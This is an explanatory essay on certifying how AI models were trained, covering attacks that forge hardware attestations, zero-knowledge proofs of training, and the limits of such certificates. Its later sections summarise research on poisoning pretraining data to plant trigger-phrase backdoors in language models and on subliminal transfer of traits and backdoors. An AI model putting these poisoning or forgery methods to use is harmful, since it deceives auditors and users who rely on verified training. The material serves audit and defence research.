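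Relying on hardware therefore means trusting a few large companies instead of an auditor. That can still be an improvement, because a company like Intel has little to gain from helping a start-up lie about its training data and a great deal to lose if the lie is discovered. The argument is weaker when the cloud operator also develops models. If Google certified one of its own models on its own cloud, its signature as operator would add little assurance beyond its own claims as developer.

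### When the Prover owns the machine

Cloud customers typically use TEEs because they distrust the provider's administrators and software. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, for example, describes model owners who worry that whoever runs the hardware will steal their weights. But cloud customers still rely on the provider's guards and locked doors to protect the hardware.

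A training certificate reverses these roles. The Verifier is now the outsider, and the party it distrusts may own the building, employ the technicians and be free to open any server.

Chantasantitam and colleagues' analysis of PAL\*M leaves out physical attacks such as tampering with the connection between processor and memory, or swapping GPUs. This is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud company. But the omission matters when a developer certifies a run in its own data centre, because the developer has physical access to the machines and therefore the best opportunity to cheat.

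The owner of the hardware also avoids some of the obstacles that stop an intruder. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail, one of the attacks described below, requires control of the operating system as well as physical access. The owner installed the operating system, so they don't have to break into it as an intruder would.

Some descriptions of TEEs omit this limit. RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a digital-asset company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

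### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Earlier research put the cost of equipment for this kind of physical attack at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that used second-hand parts and cost less than $1,000. Researchers from the same universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue, had published the WireTap attack a month before TEE.fail. The hardware for another attack, Battering RAM, costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest physical attack. Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, needs only software (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

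| Attack | Processors | What the researchers obtained | Effect on GPU attestation | Equipment cost | Vendors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon | A key for signing false attestations | None reported | Under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon | Access to read and change protected memory | None reported | Under €50 | Intel: out of scope |
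| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Intel: a key for signing false attestations. AMD: signing keys from software inside a protected machine | Passed NVIDIA's check with no TEE protection | Under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | False attestations and access to protected memory | None reported | None | AMD released fixes |
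| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX: false attestations and access to protected memory. AMD: more limited results | None reported | $159 | Both: outside their threat models |

TEE.fail comes closest to forging a training certificate. PAL\*M's reports depend on a signing key in each Intel server. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key of this kind from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any report on any computer. One of their forgeries contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

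A dishonest Prover could combine these results to sign a report that pairs the hash of its real weights with a hash of only the licensed books, omitting the pirated ones. It could then attach an attestation from a GPU that took no part in the training. Nobody appears to have tried this against PAL\*M, but its security analysis excludes physical attacks and so doesn't rule this one out.

The DDRop attack achieves something similar without a stolen key. De Meulemeester and colleagues ran a virtual machine with software of their choice and obtained a report, signed by genuine Intel hardware, that identified it as a different, trusted machine. Intel offers a stronger memory-protection mode for TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read other customers' memory only in the default mode. But they could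 forge the report for their own machine in both modes, which is the forgery a dishonest Prover needs.

The evidence on AMD is more mixed. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists attestation keys from AMD's SEV-SNP among the results of TEE.fail, but Chuang and colleagues report extracting only the keys of a program inside an AMD virtual machine. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also describes DDRop's effect on AMD as more limited. Fabricked, however, forged AMD attestations every time until AMD changed the firmware.

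Vendors have treated the physical attacks differently. Intel says it never promised that its memory encryption would stop attackers with physical access, and it did not enter WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of security flaws. Intel kept that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also rules out a fix in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to several of the researchers behind Battering RAM.

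What the companies fix depends partly on what they can change. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could alter the memory encryption in existing processors, so those machines will remain vulnerable for as long as people use them. Vendors can do more when the fault is in firmware. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that required physical access. AMD considered the flaw outside its threat model but released fixes anyway.

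### After a signing key leaks

A signature alone does not show when someone made it. A thief who extracts a machine's key in June can sign a certificate dated March, and a Verifier cannot distinguish it from a genuine one. The theft therefore casts doubt on every certificate from that machine, including those it issued before June.

The chip maker can revoke the key by announcing that Verifiers should no longer accept it. This stops new forgeries but also invalidates genuine certificates, so a developer might have to repeat an expensive training run that had nothing wrong with it.

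A trusted timestamp can show that a certificate existed before the key leaked. An independent service signs the certificate's hash together with the current time. A public log like the one Sigstore runs for signatures can serve the same purpose, provided nobody can backdate or delete its entries. If the Prover logged its certificate in March, the key leaked in June and Intel revoked it in August, a Verifier can still accept the March certificate but should reject anything logged after the leak. If nobody knows when the leak happened, the Verifier has to choose a cutoff date for the certificates it accepts.

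These measures work against a thief, but much less well against a Prover who extracts the key from its own machine. That Prover can extract the key before issuing its first certificate, log each forgery on the day it makes it, and tell nobody, so Intel would have no reason to revoke the key. In a DDRop forgery, the real hardware signs the false report, so there is no leaked key to revoke.

A log might still expose a careless forger. If each entry listed the processor, the GPUs, and the start and end times, a Verifier could look for a GPU that appeared in two training runs at once, or a machine credited with more computation than it could perform. The certificate would have to include this information, and publishing it would reveal something about the developer's operations.

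Firmware flaws also make older certificates less trustworthy. After the Fabricked fixes, a Verifier can require the new firmware, but a dishonest operator could have forged certificates before the fixes existed. A timestamp from that period confirms the certificate's age but doesn't rule out forgery.

Finally, a certificate may outlast support for the technology behind it. Intel plans to drop SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors but support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. PAL\*M uses an SGX enclave to sign its TDX reports. The old signatures will remain mathematically valid, but anyone who wants to check them much later should save Intel's public keys and revocation lists now.

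### Training in someone else's data centre

The most practical safeguard currently is to train on machines that an independent company owns and guards. Google's data centres, for instance, have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. To tamper with a server there, a developer would need accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plan. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that insiders, tampering during delivery and legal orders can still give an attacker access.

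The Verifier then needs evidence that the training happened in that data centre, which an ordinary attestation does not provide. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that anyone can run Google's published firmware at home and get a TDX report that looks as if it came from Google's cloud. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes a related weakness. Researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a secure connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the user's data to a machine the user had not checked.

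Several schemes try to add the missing information:

- **Azure's virtual TPM** has a certificate from Microsoft, which shows that the machine runs in Azure. This is already in use.
- **Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement** would let any data-centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. Resetting the machine would give it a new identity and invalidate old endorsements, which would help after a key leak. Intel has published the specification, but the essay reports that the tools are not yet available.
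- **Proof of Cloud** sends human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. Only this basic level is operating, and checking processors one by one would be slow for a large cluster.

Chuang and colleagues report that blockchain projects have begun to adopt location checks and lists of approved processors since TEE.fail. This is evidence that the approach is usable, but not that it would withstand a determined developer with an accomplice inside the data centre. It also does not address training the largest models, which may need more machines than an independent operator can spare.

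### Enclosures and inspection

A developer that keeps its own machines could put them in tamper-evident enclosures, which show whether anyone has opened them. Banks already protect payment keys with small sealed devices that erase the keys if someone breaks in. A training server is much harder to seal because it needs powerful cooling, fast cables and frequent repairs. The enclosure has to cover the memory as well as the processor, since the 2025 attacks worked without opening the chip.

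TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that AMD has announced chips designed to resist physical attacks, but they belong to its Versal line for edge devices, not its server processors. The essay from Ritual's employee also describes research into signing keys that a chip regenerates from tiny variations in its own silicon, so that probing the chip tends to destroy them. The research alone will take four years. Neither the AMD chips nor this research demonstrates that a whole training server can withstand physical attacks by its owner.

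Inspectors could look for added hardware, but someone who extracts a key can remove the equipment and keep using the key. Finding no added hardware on inspection day is therefore weak evidence that none was there the month before. It would be sounder to inspect the machine, reset its identity and seal it before training starts, then check the seal afterwards. Unlike someone who has extracted a key, a DDRop attacker needs the device in place during the forgery, so a surprise inspection has some chance of finding it. These expectations about inspection are based on reasoning rather than a trial on a training cluster.

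### Several chip makers and spot retraining

A Verifier worried about a dishonest chip maker could ask for the same run on two makers' hardware. If training repeats exactly, both certificates should contain the same hash of the weights, and a false result from one maker would cause a mismatch. Rhyner and colleagues have matched short training runs on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, so the comparison is possible, but someone has to pay for the second run. The comparison also gives less protection against a Prover who owns both machines, because neither Intel nor AMD promises to stop physical attacks.

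Having both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU in a server does not by itself mean that the data and weights are checked twice, because the GPU attests to its own configuration and relies on the virtual machine to record them. In the TEE.fail demonstration, the NVIDIA attestation was genuine, but the workload ran without protection.

Combining certificates with spot retraining gives the Verifier evidence that does not depend on the Prover's hardware. The certificate would include the hash of every checkpoint, and the Verifier would retrain a few randomly chosen segments on its own machines, much as *Training Witnesses* proposes. A Prover with a stolen key would then also need a training transcript that passes these checks. Researchers have tested attestation and segment retraining separately. A convincing test of the combination would include a Prover who has already compromised the security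 of its own hardware.

Spot retraining is best at exposing lies that affect many segments. If the Prover used the pirated books in only one segment, retraining a few random segments would probably miss it, and the Verifier would depend mainly on the certificate and on whoever had physical control of the machine.

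## Mathematical proofs that training was done as claimed

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a Verifier check a run without trusting any chip maker and without seeing the data or the weights. Researchers have produced such proofs for training steps of networks with about ten million weights, and for fine-tuning steps of much larger language models. The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce a proof. Extrapolation from the fastest published prover for full training suggests that a proof for a seven-billion-parameter language model would take about 40,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

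### What goes in and what comes out

The Prover starts by publishing commitments to its data and weights. A commitment is similar to a hash, but it mixes in a secret random value so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents. With a plain hash, anyone who suspects that a file is a particular book can hash that book and compare. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a commitment must reveal nothing about its contents, and the Prover must not be able to open it later to reveal something else.

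| | What the Verifier receives | What the Prover can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A commitment | The dataset |
| Weights | Commitments to the starting and final weights | The weights at every step |
| Procedure | The architecture, training algorithm, settings and seed | Nothing |
| Evidence | A proof, typically between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes | All intermediate results |

The Verifier runs a short program on the commitments, the procedure and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects the proof. If the Prover releases the model, it also opens the final commitment so users can compare it with the file they downloaded. The seed should be part of the procedure because a Prover who could choose it freely might plant the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

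*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the properties such a proof needs. Soundness means a dishonest Prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. Zero knowledge means the Verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Succinctness means the proof's size and the checking time grow more slowly than the computation, so a user with a laptop can check work that took many GPUs.

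### Proving one training step

The Prover has to write the training step as equations that use only addition and multiplication. In a simple example, the model has a single weight, *w*, and predicts a number *y* by multiplying an input *x* by *w*. The weight is 3, the input is 2, the correct answer is 10 and the learning rate is 1/8.

| Part of the step | Equation | In this example |
|---|---|---|
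| Forward pass: compute the prediction *p* | *p = w × x* | 6 = 3 × 2 |
| Compute the error *e* | *e = p − y* | −4 = 6 − 10 |
| Backward pass: compute the gradient *g* | *g = e × x* | −8 = −4 × 2 |
| Update: compute the new weight *w′* | *8w′ = 8w − g* | 32 = 24 + 8 |

The new weight is 4. If the Prover claimed it was 5, the last equation would read 40 = 32 and the proof would fail.

A step for a real model involves billions of such equations, so the Verifier cannot check them one by one. Proof systems use randomness to check many at once. A simple example is Freivalds' method, which checks a matrix product *C = A × B*. The Verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *A × (B × r)* with *C × r*. With exact arithmetic, the two are equal if *C* is correct and almost certainly differ if it isn't. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than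 recomputing the product. Many proofs of training use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a whole table of numbers to a claim about one value at a random point.

The Prover then has to connect the steps. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, do this with recursion in a system called Kaizen:

1. The Prover commits to the dataset and the starting weights.
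2. It carries out a training step and commits to the new weights.
3. It proves that the forward pass, backward pass and update lead from the old commitment to the new one.
4. It also proves that the proof for the previous step was valid and ended with the same old commitment.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until training ends, then gives the Verifier only the last proof.

Each proof also establishes that the previous one is valid, so the last proof covers the whole run. Its size and checking time do not depend on the number of training steps, and the Prover doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train.

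### Why proving costs so much

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while training works with fractions that the computer keeps rounding. The Prover therefore converts each value to a whole number at a fixed scale. With three decimal places, 1.234 × 5.678 becomes 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652. To return to the original scale, the Prover divides by 1,000 and drops the remainder:

*7,006,652 = 7,006 × 1,000 + 652*

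The Prover also has to prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 999. Otherwise, it could write 7,006,652 as 7,000 × 1,000 + 6,652 and pass off 7,000 as the correct result instead of 7,006. This range check needs extra equations because it isn't a simple sum or product, and the Prover has to repeat it each time it rescales a result, which happens throughout the model.

Nonlinear functions cause a similar problem. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, which requires a comparison. Softmax, which language models use in attention, requires exponentials. Many systems handle these functions by proving that each input-output pair appears in a public table. Liang and colleagues proved only a forward pass for four language models, and softmax accounted for 56% to 64% of the proving time.

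Memory is the third constraint. Ordinary training can discard intermediate results after use, but the Prover has to keep them to commit to them and prove that they are consistent with each other. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports peak memory use of 23.6 gigabytes for proving one training step of a small adapter, and 37.9 gigabytes for an adapter twice as large.

These costs explain why researchers design proof systems specifically for neural networks. According to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a general-purpose system would take more than a decade to produce a proof for the image model VGG16. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen is 24 times as fast as generic recursive proofs and needs 27 times less memory.

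### Measured results

Garg and colleagues introduced the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023 and tested it on logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In *SUMMER* (2025), Li and Fan proved training steps for a recurrent network that processes text one character at a time. The figures below for Garg and colleagues' method and for ZkAudit, a 2024 system, come from Liang and colleagues. The researchers used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

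| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 10 min for the whole run, plus about an hour for commitments | 350 MB | 30 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 (images), 10 million parameters, batch of 16 | 15 min per step | 1.63 MB | 130 ms |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 (images), 3.5 million parameters | 5.5 min per step | 9 KB | 6 ms |
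| SUMMER | Recurrent network, 12 million parameters | 70 s per step | 165 KB | 20 ms |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Small language-model adapter, 2,048 tokens | 17 s per step | 220 KB | 7.6 ms |

The fastest result for training a full network comes from an older paper, *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023). Its prover took less than a second per training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and a batch size of 64. The prover runs on a GPU and uses a proof designed specially for ReLU. It combines proofs across layers and steps without following the order of training, which makes the work easier to run in parallel.

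For now, proofs of training are most practical for fine-tuning. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapters the natural starting point because the large base model stays fixed. At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days, and the combined proof takes 132 milliseconds to check.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) also covers the forward pass, backward pass and update for adapters. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) put VeriLoRA's proving time at about 250 seconds per step for OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about three days, plus the time to link their proofs. Like a hardware certificate for fine-tuning, these proofs don't show how someone else trained the base model.

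### Proofs that skip the training steps

Liang and colleagues avoid the work of proving each training step by proving the finished model's loss on test texts. The Prover commits to the weights, the Verifier then chooses the texts, and the Prover proves what loss the committed model achieves on them. Because the commitment comes first, the Prover cannot tune the model to the test. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They calculated these estimates by adding up benchmarks of individual operations on artificial inputs, not by timing complete proofs.

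*zkLLMPoT* does not bind weights to data, although its title includes the words "proof of training". A model trained on pirated books would pass if it reached the required loss. Liang and colleagues say that their proof is not a broader guarantee of a model's provenance.

*ZKPROV* (2025) ties a language model's answers to authorised datasets but does not prove the computation that turned the data into weights. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), Tan, Gascón and colleagues instead aim to show that the final model is close to the best one for the committed data. This makes sense for models with a single best solution, such as some forms of logistic regression. But large neural networks have many good solutions, and developers usually stop training long before reaching an optimum.

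### Proving that an item was or was not in the data

*PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) proposes a two-stage procedure for copyright owners who only want to know whether a developer trained on their work. The developer first proves to a trusted authority, such as a government agency, that it trained the model correctly on a committed dataset, and the authority endorses the commitments to the weights and data. Copyright owners can then ask the developer whether individual items were in the dataset, without checking the proof of training themselves or learning anything else about the dataset.

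Sun and Zhang use a Merkle tree to prove whether an item is in the training data. Proving that an item is absent requires every possible item to have a fixed place in the tree, which the item's hash can determine. If the hash begins 0110, for example, the path from the top goes left, right, right and left. The developer proves inclusion by following the path down to the item, and exclusion by showing that the path ends at an empty branch.

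Sun and Zhang tested these proofs on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, using the hash function SHA-256:

| Images queried | Result | Hashes in the proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None in the dataset | 147 | 1 ms |
| 10 | All in the dataset | 2,530 | 79 ms |
| 1,000 | None in the dataset | 7,163 | 53 ms |
| 1,000 | All in the dataset | 246,158 | 17 s |

Proving that an item is absent takes less work than proving that it is included, as expected with this kind of tree. With 50,000 items, a path to an absent item usually reaches an empty branch after about 16 levels, while a path to an included item continues for all 256 bits of its hash.

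This experiment did not test the proof of training, which the authority needs first and which takes the most computation. Without it, the developer has only proved that the book is missing from a list. The hash also covers one exact version of an item, so a book with a single changed comma would count as absent. ZkAudit might help detect such near-copies. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it lets an auditor request the result of any chosen function once the developer has proved the training. That function could look for close matches, although proving a search through a large dataset would take a lot of computation.

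Forged datasets like those of Thudi and colleagues would fail a proof of training, because it requires every equation to hold exactly. But the proof shows only that the declared data leads to the weights, and another dataset could lead to them too. Suliman and colleagues' work suggests that finding such a dataset would be very hard.

### The gap to a seven-billion-parameter run

Sun and colleagues' prover is the most favourable basis for an estimate. If a step with 10 million parameters and 64 examples takes a full second, the prover handles 640 million parameter-examples per second. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 7 × 10^21 parameter-tokens. At the same rate, one GPU would need about 1.1 × 10^13 seconds, or roughly 350,000 years.

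| | Training | Proving |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 75,000 | 3 billion |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $150,000 | $6 billion |

The training figures assume NVIDIA A100 GPUs at 50% utilization. The proving figures rest on four assumptions:

- One token costs as much to prove, per parameter, as one of Sun and colleagues' examples.
- Their GPU is about as fast as an A100.
- The cost grows in proportion to the size of the model and the amount of data.
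- The Prover can divide the work among many GPUs without loss, and linking the steps costs nothing.

The first and last probably make the estimate too low, because a language model also needs proofs for softmax. If a step took well under a second, the estimate would fall accordingly.

The same calculation for Kaizen, which does link the steps, gives a cost about 150 million times that of training. This figure is too high because VGG-11 uses many of its weights repeatedly on each image, so counting parameters understates the work Kaizen does. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 500,000 times the training cost, which lies between the two. Even the lowest of the three estimates rules out proving a complete training run for a typical language model.

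### Different assumptions from a hardware certificate

The Prover can generate a mathematical proof on its own machines, because physical access to them does not help it prove a false claim. The proof also does not rely on an attestation key that could be stolen from the processor.

The Verifier still relies on some assumptions. Liang and colleagues' proof would be unsafe if someone found a fast way to solve the long-studied discrete logarithm problem. Balan and colleagues explain that some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which a third party or a group generates public random values. Anyone who kept the secrets behind those values could forge proofs. Someone also has to check that the equations describe training completely, since a missing range check would let the Prover choose convenient rounding errors.

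Most of these systems prove training done in fixed-point arithmetic, but developers train in floating-point formats, which round differently and so produce different weights. A developer can release the fixed-point model, but the proof does not cover a floating-point model trained separately. Freivalds' method also fails on ordinary GPU results, because the two sides of the equation it checks add numbers in different orders and so round differently.

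Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that Freivalds' method would be directly usable if models were trained with 8-bit integers, but that no leading model is trained entirely this way. OPEN-1B did most of its arithmetic this way, so a similar model might be a good test case for proofs of training.

### Proving only a sample of the steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a hybrid that proves a small part of the run in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic:

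1. Before training, the Prover publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training step.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device that the auditor controls also hashes the traffic between machines, so the Prover cannot invent a run that never took place.
3. The auditor picks a step and an operation at random.
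4. The Prover repeats that part of the run from saved weights. It then proves that the values match the published hashes and that the calculation is correct.
5. For a large matrix product, the proof checks only 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 10^20.

Unlike an auditor who retrains segments, this auditor needs neither the data nor a cluster of GPUs. For a 405-billion-parameter model that costs $100 million to train, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest this mix of checks over 100,000 steps:

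| What the Prover proves | Number of checks | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is about 0.33% of the training budget. Making the run exactly repeatable and hashing its results would add roughly 2% to 10%. They measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% from deterministic kernels on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. However, they only calculated the proving overhead, for a system that nobody has built. They expect a working prototype to take about three years. The riskiest part is the backward pass, which nobody has yet proved for a language model in native floating-point arithmetic.

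The estimate for a full step also looks low. It is based on 2,048 tokens, but a run of this size spread over 100,000 steps would process about 150 million tokens per step. The cost of checking how the weights changed grows with the number of tokens, unless the auditor also samples within the step. Even at $14,000 per step, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget.

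Sampling has the same weakness here as in segment retraining. If the Prover tampered with 1% of the steps, ten full-step proofs would have about a 10% chance of including a tampered step. About 100 of the 10,000 smaller checks would fall on tampered steps, but each covers only one operation and could easily miss the change.

Undeclared data is easier to find if it fills whole batches, because the auditor can ask the Prover to show that a random batch came from the committed dataset. If the Prover trained on *α* times the declared amount, *Q* such checks expose it with probability

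*1 − α^(−Q)*

An auditor needs seven checks for a 99% chance of detecting that a model was trained on twice the declared data, and 49 checks if it was trained on 10% more than declared. If the extra data was pirated books equal to 0.1% of the declared data, the auditor would need about 4,600 checks.

The current design covers only initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres would each need an extension. The auditor's device also cannot monitor traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware on the GPU might fill that gap, but this would bring back some of the reliance on chip makers that the proof was meant to remove.

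## What a valid certificate leaves unproved

If every check on a model's certificate succeeds, the weights did result from the declared code and data. As for safety, Aguirre and Millet first write that a Verifier can attest that the fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but they later list the detection of poisoned models and datasets among the problems their project has yet to address.

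The two statements are compatible only if the first is read narrowly. A certificate from a tool like AICert can rule out certain ways of adding a backdoor, such as editing the weights after training or training on undeclared data. But if the declared data contains poisoned examples, or the starting model already has a backdoor, the certificate is still valid even though the model is unsafe. The same limit applies to the claim that a Verifier can confirm the absence of copyrighted data. The certificate identifies the dataset, but somebody still has to search it for copyrighted work.

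### Poisoned documents in the declared data

A developer can collect poisoned documents without knowing it, because most pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier research's assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model.

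The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on 20 tokens per parameter, so training the largest used 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean data. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

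The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A Verifier therefore cannot dismiss a few hundred suspicious documents just because they are a tiny share of the data.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during pretraining. The backdoor makes the model useless when the trigger appears but does little other harm. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The figure of 250 may not apply to more harmful or more complicated behaviour.

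Later work gives mixed evidence on whether the effects of poisoning survive further training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors from poisoned pretraining data can survive clean post-training and leave scores on capability tests unchanged. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined a milder effect, where poisoned text made a model favour one named entity over another. Fine-tuning removed about 60% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters and more than 85% in models with about 0.7 billion and 1.3 billion.

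The amount of clean data can also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments with a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when its input contains the name Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Diluting the poisoned examples with some clean data strengthened the effect, but too much clean data weakened it when there were few poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore depends on the model, the behaviour and the stage of training, so an auditor cannot treat 250 as a safety threshold.

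### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Someone who read the whole dataset could still miss subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote about something else. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned the same kind of model on the rest. After fine-tuning, the model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Cloud and colleagues also passed on harmful behaviour in this way.

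Gisler and colleagues then tried ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with fine-tuning on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. The increases for elephants and wolves were below three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. The preference for dolphins rose almost as much, by 18.1 points, when the original sentences insulted dolphins.

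Subliminal learning would be a serious problem for an auditor if it happened often, but it seems to depend heavily on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in openly available models only when they trained adapters, and most strongly with adapters of a certain size. The effect disappeared when they updated all the weights, and tended to disappear when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. They could not examine OpenAI's models in the same way because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

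*Beyond Owls* (2026) likewise finds that subliminal learning is sensitive to the setup, but reports that it can also transfer a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agentic task. An auditor therefore cannot rule out subliminal learning, even though it is too unreliable for an attacker to count on.

An auditor could instead use data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour regardless of what the example is about. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tests three such methods on three models. On Qwen2.5-3B, removing the examples that the best method ranked highest worked well against a preference for dogs but less well against one for elephants. On OLMo-3-7B, ranking whole examples was mostly no better than chance. A different technique did better at picking out individual tokens, but it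 requires comparison models with other preferences, which an auditor would rarely have. The auditor would also need to know which behaviour to look for.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, a method that identifies and prevents the transfer without harming the model's performance on its task. The traits studied were again animal preferences, so the method still needs to be tested on a dangerous trait.

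Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where synthetic data came from and testing the model that generated it. A training certificate could support this if it included the hash of that model's weights and evidence that the model generated the data.

### Starting weights that someone else trained

A certificate for fine-tuning does not cover the origin of the starting weights. A developer may misrepresent that origin, for example by presenting a modified copy of another model as one trained from scratch. Several tests can show whether two models share an ancestor.

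Cisco released a free tool for this in 2026, the Model Provenance Kit. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, it first compares the two models' architectures. If that doesn't settle the matter, it combines five comparisons of the weights into a score between 0 and 1:

| Part of the model | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) | Their positions relative to one another, which survive fine-tuning |
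| Sizes of the embeddings | Their distribution, which reflects how common words were in training |
| Normalization layers (small layers that rescale values) | Their weights, which change little during fine-tuning |
| Layers from first to last | How the overall size of the weights varies with depth |
| Individual weights in matching layers | Their values, which are essentially uncorrelated in independently trained models |

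Cisco tested the kit on 55 pairs of related models and 56 unrelated pairs. The kit classified 107 of the 111 correctly, and the published rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy. The errors involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers of half the width.

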